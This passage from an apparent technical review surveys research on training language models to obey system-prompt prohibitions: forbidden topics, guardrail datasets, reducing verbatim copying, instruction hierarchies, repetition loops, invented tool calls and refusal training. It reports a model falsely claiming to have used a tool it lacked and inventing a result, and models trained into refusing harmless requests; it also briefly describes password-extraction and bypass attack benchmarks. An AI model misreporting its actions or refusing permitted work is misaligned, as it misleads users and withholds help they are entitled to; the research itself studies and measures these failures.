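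The judge looked for any direct or indirect mention of the forbidden topic, and in some test conversations the user asks about that topic outright. A refusal such as "I'm afraid I can't discuss Adidas" could therefore count as a violation. Some of the remaining 15% and some of GPT-4's 13% may be refusals of this kind.

The prompt in this comparison was better than a bare ban because it also told the model what to discuss instead. But the researchers did not try other wordings or worked examples, and OpenHermes was a poor model to prompt. It often answered the question about the forbidden topic and then apologised. The same instruction worked better in Llama-2-13B-Chat and much better in GPT-4. Newer open models also respond to bans, as in the Taboo experiment. Training could still help them, since Rana found that failed bans often shift the model in the right direction, but not far enough.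 The gain in percentage points would probably be smaller, however, because these models already violate bans less often.

### The rules of real chatbots

Most operators give a model more than one rule. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected system prompts from custom chatbots published on OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat, and found an average of 5.1 checkable rules per prompt, which they call guardrails.

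One test of how models cope with many rules used a prompt for a pirate adventure game, with between 1 and 20 added instructions to print a certain text under a certain condition. A script triggered each rule in turn, and a model passed only if it obeyed all of them. As the number of rules grew, the pass rate fell towards zero for all five models tested, including the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Part of this drop is expected because a model that obeys each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, passes a test of 20 rules only 12% of the time. All five were existing models accessed through an API, so the test doesn't show whether DPO would help with long lists of rules.

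For training, Mu and colleagues built a dataset called RealGuardrails from 1,850 of the collected prompts. For each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about five user messages that fit the rules and five that conflict with them. The preference pairs cover 1,000 of these prompts. In each pair, GPT-4o wrote the chosen response. Mistral 7B, which fails to follow system prompts more often, wrote three replies, and Claude picked the worst as the rejected response. For example, one system prompt tells the chatbot to always answer as the investor Paul Graham. The chosen response does so, while the rejected one opens by saying it comes from an AI.

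This produced 9,968 pairs. The researchers added 10,000 pairs from each of two other datasets. In the first, the rejected response answers the same question but follows a different system prompt. In the second, the rejected response answers a version of the request with looser constraints.

The added pairs may matter a lot. In the RealGuardrails pairs, the chosen and rejected responses come from different models, so a model could learn to tell them apart by favouring GPT-4o's style over Mistral's. A rejected reply written for a different system prompt may be just as fluent as the chosen one, so the model has to use the prompt to tell which is right. Mu and colleagues report results only for the three datasets together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

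An operator could get a similar contrast from a single model. *CARL* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B on planning problems with constraints, using correct answers to the full problem as chosen responses and answers generated without the constraints as rejected ones. Nike could sample replies with and without the ban on Adidas, but it would have to check them, because many replies generated without the ban will not mention Adidas anyway. For refusals, Li and colleagues at Bilibili compared chosen responses written by people with ones the model itself produced when prompted to refuse, and adopted the model's own.

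### What DPO added to imitation

Mu and colleagues first fine-tuned four base models on good examples of replies to system prompts, then ran DPO. They used five tests:

- The handwritten test has 239 messages that fit or conflict with 14 real system prompts the models had not seen. About half of the cases add a list of banned words.
- The distractor test fills the conversation with examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, and checks whether the model still follows its system prompt.
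- S-RuLES sets rules for games and security tasks, such as revealing a key only to one named user.
- TensorTrust uses attacks written by players of an online game, who try to get past a password or make the model reveal it.
- S-IFEval puts IFEval's checkable constraints in the system prompt.

GPT-4o judged the replies to the first two tests and agreed with the researchers' labels on 94% of a sample of 134. The table gives the percentage passed after SFT and then after DPO.

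| Base model | Handwritten | Distractors | S-RuLES | TensorTrust | S-IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46.0 → 64.9 | 24.6 → 66.7 | 72.9 → 72.7 | 73.1 → 77.1 | 59.4 → 77.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.6 → 56.5 | 26.6 → 52.2 | 64.9 → 67.1 | 64.8 → 74.8 | 39.8 → 69.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 31.0 → 45.6 | 26.4 → 49.0 | 76.9 → 69.5 | 64.1 → 68.8 | 44.5 → 64.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.7 → 56.9 | 31.5 → 74.0 | 64.0 → 63.4 | 63.9 → 54.9 | 53.8 → 68.7 |

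DPO greatly improved every model's scores on the handwritten, distractor and S-IFEval tests. It mostly made little difference on S-RuLES, though OLMo's score fell by seven points. Both S-RuLES and TensorTrust contain many deliberate attacks, whereas the training messages were mostly ordinary requests that happened to conflict with a rule.

Qwen's lower TensorTrust score after DPO combines one improvement with two declines. The model resisted 75.8% of attempts to get past the password, up from 35.8%, so a test of wrongly granted access alone would have shown a large improvement. But it let in only 49.0% of users who gave the right password, down from 84.5%, and protected the password from only 40.0% of extraction attempts, down from 71.4%.

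SimPO did much worse than DPO. Its training was unstable at the learning rate that suited DPO. At a tenth of that rate, it raised Llama 3 8B's score only from 46.0% to 48.5% on the handwritten test and from 24.6% to 28.4% on the distractor test. The researchers suspect that SimPO suffered because it has no reference model to keep the trained model close to its starting point. Results from two learning rates are weak evidence for ranking the methods, though, especially as SimPO did better than DPO in Meng and colleagues' tests, where each method had its own settings.

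### Alternatives that leave the weights unchanged

The results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are more useful for comparing training with prompting, because that model could already follow system prompts. Mu and colleagues tested it as released, with two techniques that need no training, and after several kinds of training.

| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Handwritten | Distractors | S-RuLES | TensorTrust | S-IFEval |
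|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 47.3 | 61.9 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 66.2 |
| Double-checking | 51.5 | 69.8 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 70.4 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 57.7 | 78.8 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 77.2 |
| SFT | 50.6 | 29.2 | 78.7 | 77.1 | 64.3 |
| DPO | 72.0 | 83.3 | 58.0 | 46.9 | 77.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 66.9 | 81.0 | 83.2 | 78.5 | 83.8 |

In double-checking, the model receives its own reply and an instruction to edit it to follow the system prompt better. This improved results on three tests but worsened them on the two with many attacks.

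Classifier-free guidance runs the model twice for each token, once with the rule in the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference. If $p_r(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ with the rule and $p_0(w)$ its probability without, the software samples from

$$\ln\hat{p}(w) = \ln p_0(w) + \gamma\,\big[\ln p_r(w) - \ln p_0(w)\big]$$

after rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. With $\gamma = 1$, this is ordinary sampling with the rule in the prompt. Suppose the ban lowers the probability of "Adidas" from 10% to 4%. At $\gamma = 2$, guidance lowers it further, to about 1.5%. But if the ban backfires and raises the probability from 10% to 15%, guidance raises it to about 22%. Mu and colleagues also exclude any token with less than a tenth of the probability of the most likely one, so that guidance can't promote a token that makes no sense.

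The guidance scores in the table are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried ten strengths above 1 and reported the best for each test, chosen using the test cases themselves. When they reran the model without guidance in the same set-up, it scored 62.3% on S-RuLES, so guidance added less than two points there. On the distractor test in that set-up, guidance raised the score from 63.3% to 78.8%, close to what training achieved.

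Castricato and colleagues also tried guidance at a strength of 1.5, but it made almost no difference to either the original OpenHermes models or their trained ones. This makes sense for the original models, since the ban had no average effect for guidance to amplify. Guidance added at most about three points to Mu and colleagues' model after SFT and DPO. It seems to add little once training has strengthened the prompt's effect.

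Moving the constraints from the system message to the start of the user's message is even simpler than guidance and raised S-IFEval scores as much. When Mu and colleagues did this, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct met every constraint in 77.9% of test cases instead of 66.6%. DPO alone reached 77.0%, and SFT followed by DPO reached 83.8%. The operator controls the software that assembles the prompt, so they can move the rules without training the model. This could backfire if a user contradicts the rules, because the model may then treat both as requests from the same person, and S-IFEval doesn't test such conflicts.

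The researchers didn't try rewording the rules or searching automatically for a better prompt, so the "as released" row doesn't show the best that prompting can do. On the handwritten test, however, training scored at least nine points higher than guidance. Both the released model and the one trained with SFT and DPO did worse on cases with banned-word lists than on the rest.

SFT alone cut the distractor score from 61.9% to 29.2%, and adding DPO raised it to 81.0%. DPO alone scored highest on the handwritten and distractor tests but made the model worse at guarding passwords. GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses in the RealGuardrails pairs but scored only 54.6% on the distractor test, well below the model trained with both SFT and DPO. As in the experiment with section headings, preference tuning can make a model go further than its examples do. General knowledge fell slightly, from 68.0% to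 66.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

### Copied text

A model can also reproduce passages from its training data word for word, which may infringe copyright or reveal private information. A simple ban on copying is hard to obey, because the model has no list of what it has memorised. *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) trained models to prefer paraphrases of memorised passages over the originals.

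The training pairs came from a million web documents in the Pile, a public collection of training text. The model was given the first 64 tokens of each document and wrote the next 32. The 16,000 passages it reproduced most closely became the rejected responses. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct paraphrased each one to make the chosen response, keeping the meaning and roughly the length. Training used standard DPO with β = 0.1. Although people wrote the rejected passages, the passages resemble the model's own violations because the model can complete them almost exactly.

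In this plain form, the prompt contains no rule. A second version puts either "Copying: No" or "Copying: Yes" in the system prompt. The paraphrase is the preferred response under "No" and the original passage is preferred under "Yes", so the model can't succeed by always avoiding memorised text. A third version mixes the paraphrase pairs with general preference data to protect the model's other abilities.

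The table shows results for Tülu 3 8B, which had already been trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. "Web" is the percentage of web passages that the model continued nearly word for word. "Creative" is the percentage overlap between the model's stories, poems and speeches and the Pile, measured in sequences of 11 tokens (roughly words). "Quotations" is the percentage of well-known books and poems that the model could quote on request, where higher is better.

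| Treatment | Web | Creative | Quotations | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 8.7 | 28.0 | 78.2 | 32.8 |
| System prompt against copying | 16.0 | 8.4 | 17.3 | 78.2 | 32.8 |
| ParaPO on random passages | 18.3 | 7.1 | 24.5 | 79.3 | 33.9 |
| Plain ParaPO | 15.7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 74.3 | 32.6 |
| Plain ParaPO, mixed data | 16.7 | 7.1 | 16.5 | 78.2 | 34.1 |
| "Copying: No" | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 53.2 | 5.2 |
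| "Copying: Yes" | 14.4 | 8.6 | 21.0 | 77.3 | 26.4 |
| "Copying: No", mixed data | 7.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 71.9 | 23.9 |
| "Copying: Yes", mixed data | 16.1 | 8.6 | 27.5 | 76.2 | 34.8 |

On web text, plain ParaPO did barely better than the system prompt (15.7% against 16.0%), and the model almost lost its ability to quote. ParaPO did much better than the prompt in creative writing, where it reduced overlap to 5.5%. There was little to measure on book passages because the untreated model continued only 1.2% of them nearly word for word.

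The version with both the switch and mixed data comes closest to what an operator would want. When the prompt forbade copying, it continued 7.6% of web passages, less than half the rate under the system prompt alone. When the prompt allowed copying, it could quote almost as well as the untreated model, but its web copying rate was still 16.1%, below the original 19.9%.

Forbidding copying also made the replies worse. With the mixed data, the IFEval score fell by 6.3 points and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 8.9 points. Without the mixed data, web copying almost disappeared, but the win rate fell to 5.2%. For a shop's chatbot, the worse replies would outweigh the benefit of less copying, so an operator would want to turn the ban on only for tasks where copying is a risk, such as writing a story.

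The prompt may have side effects that the table doesn't show. Its IFEval and AlpacaEval 2 scores are identical to those of the untreated model, so Chen and colleagues probably measured them without the prompt. They tested only one wording, which told the model to write text "completely original and free from any existing text on the Internet", and they didn't try adding worked examples. The switch trained with ParaPO responds to two fixed phrases that appeared throughout training. It is unknown whether it would respond to a ban worded differently, and the paper leaves training on varied system prompts to later work. The forbidden-topic experiment gives stronger evidence of generalization, because every test involved names that the model had not seen in training.

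### What the model learns from memorised passages

Chen and colleagues also ran ParaPO on random web passages to find out whether using memorised text matters. The next table compares several treatments on two models that had not been trained to follow instructions. "Books" is the percentage of book passages that the model continued nearly word for word.

| Treatment | Llama 3.1 8B: web | Books | Creative | Qwen2.5 7B: web | Books | Creative |
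|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 35.3 | 1.8 | 15.1 |
| SFT on the paraphrases | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 35.0 | 1.8 | 15.4 |
| ParaPO on random passages | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 33.1 | 1.8 | 12.5 |
| ParaPO on memorised passages | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 29.5 | 0.6 | 10.2 |

Training on memorised passages worked better than training on random ones throughout, and nearly all of the reduction in Llama's copying of book passages depended on it. But random passages achieved about three quarters of the reduction in Llama's web copying and about half of the reduction in copying in creative writing for both models. Part of the effect may come from training the model to prefer a language model's style to ordinary web text, whether or not it has memorised the passage. Random passages also had almost no side effects for Tülu, whose IFEval and AlpacaEval 2 scores rose slightly and whose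 quotations mostly stayed intact. They may be the better choice if the aim is only a modest reduction in copying in creative writing.

Imitating the paraphrases achieved little, which supports using rejected responses here. Unlearning methods, which lower the probability of a chosen set of texts, removed almost all copying of the books in that set but left Llama's overlap in creative writing almost unchanged, at 16.9% to 17.7%.

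The training seems to teach a model to stop reciting a memorised passage partway through. In Tülu's stories, the overlap in sequences of 11 fell from 7.5% to 3.8%, while the overlap in sequences of five barely changed (97.4% to 97.0%). On 10,000 new web documents, ParaPO lowered the probability of text the model had found highly predictable more than it lowered the probability of other text. It had little effect on copying that isn't word for word. The share of stories that reused several characters from a known book rose from 5.9% to 6.4%, and the share that reused several events fell from 2.0% to 1.2%.

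Training a model not to copy memorized text also makes it worse at quoting, because both rely on the same memory. Plain ParaPO reduced the Llama base model's quotation score from 26.5% to 1.5%. The switch lets Tülu quote again, so the passages are still in the weights. As with toxic text, DPO suppressed the output without removing the ability to produce it, so this kind of training is unsuitable when the text must be deleted.

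### Newer methods and stronger baselines

In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Bolliger and Jäger (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct conflicting instructions from five sources, listed here from highest to lowest priority: the platform's policy, the developer's system prompt, the user's settings, the user's message and the output of tools. The model was meant to follow the higher-priority source. It did so in 24.5% of conflicts before training, 33.2% after SFT and 81.4% after DPO.

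The 57-point gain was measured with special marker tokens separating the sources. The untrained model had never seen these tokens and gave an empty reply in about half of the conflicts. When the researchers presented the same conflicts as plain text, the untrained model followed the higher source 66.0% of the time and the DPO model 79.0%, so training gained about 13 points over an ordinary prompt. SFT alone lowered the plain-text score to 49.3%.

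DPO also made the model refuse 12.0% of harmless requests that resembled conflicts, up from 4.4%. To reduce this, Bolliger and Jäger required a larger margin for more serious violations:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\sigma(\beta M - \delta), \qquad \delta = 0.3\,(j-i)(4-i)$$

Here $M$ is the usual DPO margin. The model should follow the instruction at level $i$ and ignore the one at level $j$, where level 0 is the highest. If a customer's message (level 3) contradicts Nike's system prompt (level 1), $\delta$ is 1.8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin has to reach 18 before the loss drops to its starting value in ordinary DPO. For harmless requests, $\delta$ is zero. This version followed the higher source in 83.8% of conflicts and refused only 5.7% of the harmless requests. Each result comes from one training run, so the small gain in obedience could be due to chance.

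Reinforcement learning can also be used to balance compliance with the system prompt against usefulness to the user. *HIPO* (2026) scores the two separately and treats compliance as a constraint with a target of 0.7. The weight on compliance changes during training, so the operator does not have to set it in advance.

Li, Li and Que (2026) argue in *DUET* that whole-response DPO is poorly suited to prohibitions, because a long reply may break the rule in only a few tokens. In their method, the model being trained writes replies, and two copies of a teacher model process each one. One copy has the prohibition in its prompt, with a reminder to obey it, and the other does not. Training concentrates on the 10% of token positions where the copies' predictions differ most, plus two tokens on either side of each. It moves the model's predictions towards those of the copy with the prohibition and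 away from those of the other. One of the training targets amplifies the difference between the copies with the same formula as classifier-free guidance. DUET in effect builds guidance into the weights, so the trained model needs to run only once per token.

The researchers tested DUET on Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using rules about private data, competitors, internal procedures and similar matters. Of the 700 test requests, 600 invited the model to break a rule, either openly or in innocent-sounding words, and 200 of these involved prohibitions from outside the training set. The other 100 were legitimate requests from the same businesses. The trained models obeyed the rules 72.3% to 85.2% of the time when invited to break them and scored 88% to 93% on the legitimate requests, well ahead of the prompted teacher.

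## Training a fixed prohibition into the weights

If a prohibition never needs switching off, an operator can train it into the weights and leave it out of the prompt. Examples include rules against repeating the same line until the length limit and against reporting results from a tool that does not exist. DPO has worked well against repetition loops and partly against invented tool calls. It failed to make a small Brazilian model refuse harmful requests, even though the training metrics looked excellent.

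### Repetition loops

Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, trained five open-weight models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to transcribe scanned pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. Each model receives an image of a page and writes a JSON record with separate fields for the header, footer, margins and main text. Occasionally a model falls into a loop, repeating the same words until it reaches the output limit, because each repetition makes the next more probable. These loops tie up servers that could be processing other pages. Cardoso and colleagues estimate that replacing them with requests of average length could cut total processing time by over 42% in some scenarios.

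The researchers first used SFT on reference transcriptions. This reduced loops in four of the models without eliminating them, and increased them in the fifth. SFT probably fell short because the transcriptions contain no loops, so it teaches a model to continue correct text but not to recover after writing a line three times. Cardoso and colleagues argue that maximising the likelihood of the training text can itself encourage loops, whereas DPO explicitly lowers the probability of a whole looping output. No experiment tested this explanation in isolation.

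To build the preference pairs, the researchers collected five candidate transcriptions for each of 23,726 pages. Four came from fine-tuned models that had done well after SFT, and the fifth was the reference transcription. A much larger open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored each candidate from 0 to 1,000 on completeness, accuracy, formatting and adherence to the JSON format. Five candidates make ten possible pairs per page, or 237,260 in total, which they filtered to 49,170. Wherever possible, they kept looping outputs as rejected responses.

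The table shows the results on 496 test pages. An output counts as a loop if it reaches the length limit and contains repeated passages. The accuracy score runs from 0 to 1 and averages two measures of similarity to the correct text.

| Model | Loops before training | Loops after SFT | Loops after DPO | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% | 1.01% | 0.40% | 0.928 | 0.927 |
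| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62% | 1.61% | 0.20% | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42% | 1.61% | 1.01% | 0.904 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60% | 3.23% | 1.41% | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.96% | 16.13% | 4.03% | 0.640 | 0.654 |

One page is 0.2% of the test, so most of these rates come from a few loops. DPO reduced the number of loops from eight to one for Nanonets, but only from eight to five for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which could be chance. For olmOCR, the paper reports a rate of 0.40% in one place and 0.60% in another, which would be two or three pages. All five models improved, and Gemma's drop from 80 loops to 20 is far too large to be chance. Accuracy barely changed in most models, though Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost 0.026.

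Gemma was probably not one of the four models that supplied candidates, because its accuracy after SFT was so low. If it wasn't, it learned to avoid loops by training on loops from other models, so the rejected responses did not have to be on-policy.

The results don't show how much the looping examples contributed. If the four models looped on 2% of the pages, their 94,904 outputs contained about 1,900 loops. Each loop could appear in at most four pairs, so at least 85% of the final pairs contained no loop and contrasted a better transcription with a worse one. Training on those pairs alone, or doing more SFT, might also have reduced loops, but the published comparison includes neither.

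Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (2026) describes a similar recipe that reduced looping in a small reasoning model. After SFT, the model wrote six candidate answers to each prompt, and a judge model picked the best as the chosen response. If any candidate looped, it became the rejected response regardless of its score. Otherwise, the lowest-scoring candidate did. SFT barely changed the loop rate, from 15.74% to 14.98%, but DPO cut it to 4.32%. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for repeated phrases then reduced it to 0.36%.

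An operator can also reduce loops without training. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to the sampling software that penalises a token only if it would extend an exact repeat of earlier text, which reduced such extensions by 47%. *Jais 3* (2026) and Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) instead describe training on just the token where a loop starts.

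### Invented tool calls

Many models can use tools, such as a search engine or a weather service. The system prompt lists the available tools, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and the software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. If no suitable tool is available, the model should say so, but it may instead call a tool that isn't on the list or make up a result.

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) built a test for this in *The Reasoning Trap*, using 296 tools and, for each one, two requests that only that tool can fulfil. In one task, the user asks for the tool by name, but the prompt offers no tools. In the other, the user describes a job without naming a tool, and the prompt offers only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

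When a user asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find a restaurant's address using a tool it didn't have, the model claimed to have used the tool and gave an address in "Foodville, USA". A program that checks tool calls against the list of available tools would miss this, because the model made no formal call. The researchers therefore used DeepSeek-R1 as a judge and checked some of its decisions by hand.

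They tried two remedies on ReCall-7B, a version of the same Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before calling tools. One was a prompt instruction, "You must not use any tools that are not explicitly provided to you." The other was DPO with two kinds of pairs. When the right tool was missing, the chosen response said so and the rejected one invented a call and its output. When the tool was available, the chosen response used it correctly and the rejected one declined to help, so that the model would not learn to decline everything.

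The table gives the percentage of responses in which the model invents or misuses a tool. The task reward measures how well the model completes jobs for which it has the right tools, and higher is better.

| Model | No tool offered | Irrelevant tool offered | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
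| ReCall-7B | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| ReCall-7B with the prompt | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| ReCall-7B after DPO | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

When no tool was offered, DPO reduced violations by 34 points, while the prompt reduced them by three. But with DPO, the model also lost nearly half of the task reward it had gained from reinforcement learning. Across all five rows, violations rise with reward, so DPO may have partly reversed the earlier training instead of teaching the model to tell available tools from missing ones.

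Yin and colleagues suggest that DPO made the model too cautious, but they report only the overall reward, which doesn't show whether the model declined tasks it had the tools for or attempted them and failed. They also call the trade-off between reliability and ability unavoidable, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one model and one version of each remedy.

The prompt was also a weak baseline. The rest of the system prompt explains how to call functions but doesn't say what to do if none of them fits. Adding an instruction to tell the user which tool is missing might have worked better, since specifying a default response helped in the experiment with simulated survey respondents.

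ReCall-7B is an extreme case, and some newer open models rarely need a remedy. With no remedy applied, Kimi K2 invented tools in 1.0% of the tests with no tool and misused or invented them in 15.5% of the tests with an irrelevant tool. The rates were higher for the version trained to reason, at 4.4% and 21.3%. An operator who can change models may gain more from switching than from either remedy.

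### Using a prompt to write the training data

Operators usually want a model to decline harmful requests whatever the prompt says, so refusals are a natural target for training. The preference pairs then need refusals as the chosen responses. For Bilibili's 1.9-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues used refusals that the model wrote under a system prompt instead of ones written by people.

The human-written refusal in their example apologises, says it can't answer for now and invites another question. The model's own refusal explains why the request is harmful and offers advice on computer security instead.

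Li and colleagues report that training on the human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and caused catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities it had learned earlier. They attribute this to perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model:

$$\text{perplexity}(y|x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\ln\pi(y|x)\right)$$

Perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 20 if each has a probability of 0.05. The human-written refusals had high perplexity.

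Text with high perplexity can lead to larger changes in the weights, so training on unfamiliar wording may disturb the model more. When training raises a token's log-probability, the gradient on the token's logit is proportional to one minus its probability, which is 0.95 for a token at 5% and 0.10 for a token at 90%. High perplexity does not by itself raise the DPO loss, because the margin starts at zero for every pair.

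The excess refusals may also occur because a stock apology fits any question, so training could make it more likely in response to harmless requests too. A refusal that discusses the specific request should be less likely to have this effect. Li and colleagues don't report refusal rates or measure forgetting, so both explanations are guesses.

The same approach could train a model to follow a prohibition that a prompt enforces only imperfectly. Nike could instruct the model to recommend only Nike shoes, sample replies, and keep those that obey the instruction and help the customer. Each would become a chosen response, paired with a rejected response that answers the same question but names Adidas. Nike would then remove the instruction from the training prompts, so that the model learns to reply as if the instruction were still there.

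A prompt too unreliable for customers can still be good enough to produce training data, because Nike can discard the failures. If 40% of the prompted replies name Adidas, collecting 10,000 valid ones takes about 16,700 samples. But the hardest questions, on which the prompt always fails, produce no chosen responses. Nike would need to get those responses another way, such as by having a model rewrite replies to remove the name.

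### A large margin and no refusals

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to train refusals with DPO. Manacá-1B is a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch for Brazilian Portuguese. After SFT on general instructions, it complied with nearly every harmful request.

One attempt used preference pairs from an existing dataset and brought no improvement. Another used on-policy pairs, in which a refusal was preferred to the model's own compliant reply. The table shows two training runs on those pairs with $\beta = 0.1$.

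| Learning rate | Steps | Reward for refusals | Margin | Training pairs ranked correctly | Refusals on new harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 24 | about 0 | 0.006 | 56% | No effect |
| $1\times10^{-6}$ | 153 | 0.85 | 1.03 | About 100% | 0 of 16 |

After the longer run, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly but still refused none of the new requests. Its replies had not changed even on training prompts, as the model card for the first version, *Manacá-1B-Instruct* (2026), also reports. The remaining attempt, which used the newer version with about 28,400 public preference pairs and a second public dataset, didn't make the model safer either.

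Menezes and colleagues call the margin in the longer run perfect, but a margin has no maximum. Training software normally multiplies the logged values by β, so a logged margin of 1.03 corresponds to a margin $M$ of 10.3. Similarly, a logged reward of 0.85 means that the log-probability of the refusals rose by 8.5 on average, which makes them about 4,900 times as likely. The chosen responses gained probability, so likelihood displacement can't explain the failure.

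Training can make a particular refusal 4,900 times as likely, yet the model may still rarely produce it. If the refusal has 40 tokens and the gain is spread evenly across them, each token's log-probability rises by about 0.21, which makes the token 24% more likely. A first token that had a probability of 1% would then have a probability of 1.24%, and the model would still almost always start by complying.

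The gain could also come mostly from later tokens. Training uses teacher forcing, which calculates each token's probability given the earlier tokens of the supplied response. A model can therefore get better at finishing a refusal without becoming more likely to start one. Menezes and colleagues explain the failure similarly, arguing that the margin compares two fixed texts, while the model's behaviour depends on the first token it picks when it generates freely.

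Their explanation is plausible, but they did not measure the first token's probability. It also seems to conflict with *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, which argues that DPO concentrates its signal on the first few tokens of a refusal. With open weights, the explanation would be easy to check by comparing the probability of typical refusal openings before and after training.

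The training may have been too short. At a margin of 1.03, the factor that scales DPO's gradient is 0.26, just over half its starting value of 0.5, so the pairs were still having an effect. Cardoso and colleagues trained for three to five passes over 49,170 pairs in batches of 32, or at least 4,600 steps, compared with 153 for Manacá. Menezes and colleagues report no margins or step counts for the attempt with the public pairs, so that attempt doesn't show whether training length was the cause.

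The 16-request test could also have missed a small improvement, because a model that refuses 17% of the time would refuse none of the 16 requests in about one test out of 20. But a refusal rate that low would be of little use to an operator.

### Refusals learned by imitation

Menezes and colleagues successfully trained a model to refuse harmful requests, using supervised fine-tuning on 1,539 example refusals. They mixed in general instruction data, as well as helpful replies to harmless requests so that the model wouldn't refuse those too. They needed three tries to get the balance right, testing each on 16 harmful and 34 harmless requests.

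| Version | Helpful examples | Share of general data | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 145 | 10.6% | 100% | 50.0% |
| v3 | 145 | 48.7% | 87.5% | 23.5% |
| v4 | 280 | 48.3% | 93.8% | 11.8% |

The extra helpful examples in v4 gave more weight to requests for help with someone in a crisis, which v3 had sometimes refused. In a larger test, v4 refused 97.2% of 218 new harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. Before this training, the same model had refused only 1% to 3% of harmful requests. An automatic check had counted six replies to harmful requests as failures, but a manual review found that four were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was a real failure.

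The researchers also varied the share of general data while keeping the other data fixed. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 32.4% with 10% general data to 5.9% with 50%, then rose to 11.8% with 60%. The increase is only two replies, so it may be noise. The large drop before it is more convincing and shows how much over-suppression depends on the rest of the training data.

The researchers changed the data as well as the loss, so the success of SFT doesn't prove that it trains refusals better than DPO. A fair comparison would run SFT on the chosen refusals from the on-policy DPO attempt. If that changed the model's behaviour, the DPO loss or its settings would probably have caused DPO's failure.

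### Why DPO worked in some cases and not in others

Whether SFT is enough may depend on where in the output the unwanted behavior begins. SFT on refusals trains the opening words, which determine whether a model refuses. Loops begin mid-output, after text that appears in the looping rejected responses used for DPO but never in the correct examples used for SFT. This would explain why SFT was enough for refusals but did not eliminate loops. Nobody has tested this directly, for instance by comparing SFT and DPO on both problems in the same model.

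DPO may also work better if the model already produces valid outputs. After SFT, the transcription models finished 84% to 99% of pages without a loop, whereas Manacá almost never refused a harmful request. But DPO can help even when a model violates the prohibition every time. In tests with an irrelevant tool, it reduced the rate at which ReCall-7B misused or invented a tool from 100% to 71.4%. The Qwen model behind ReCall-7B had responded correctly in 45% of those tests, so DPO may have revived an ability that reinforcement learning had suppressed. Manacá had no earlier stage at which it reliably refused.

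Menezes and colleagues attribute the failure to a strong tendency to comply, combined with too little data. Their attempt with 28,400 public pairs suggests that more data alone doesn't help, but it only partly tests whether too little data was a cause, because those pairs came from outside sources. The other explanations, including short training and a first token that hardly changed, remain guesses.

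If valid replies still don't appear in samples as the margin grows, SFT on some valid replies could make them common enough for DPO to reinforce. Menezes and colleagues tried DPO only before their safety SFT, not on v4, which already refused harmful requests. Training v4 with DPO on pairs that prefer a helpful reply to a needless refusal might have reduced its remaining 9.2% rate of such refusals.

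## Preference training on the single token where an unwanted output begins

Some unwanted outputs begin at a token that a program can find, such as the first token of a banned name. The text before that token and most of the text after it may be faultless. In such cases, preference training can compare the unwanted token with other tokens the model could have written in the same place, rather than compare whole responses.

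### One bad word in a long response

*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) describes a rejected answer to a mathematics problem that contains one wrong number. DPO penalises the correct arithmetic as well as the wrong number. Suppose a rejected 300-token story is fine except for one overused name. Lowering the name's log-probability by 3 widens the margin between the preferred and rejected stories by 3. Lowering every token's log-probability by 0.01 widens it by the same amount but barely changes how often the name appears.

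The Ling Team avoided the problem for formatting errors by masking every token except the errors themselves. Training on a single token also avoids it, and doesn't require a complete rejected response.

### Finding overused phrases

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, applied single-token training to "slop", the words and phrases that language models use far more than people do. To find them, the researchers had each model write 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts on Reddit. For every word or phrase $p$, they then calculated

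$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{model}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

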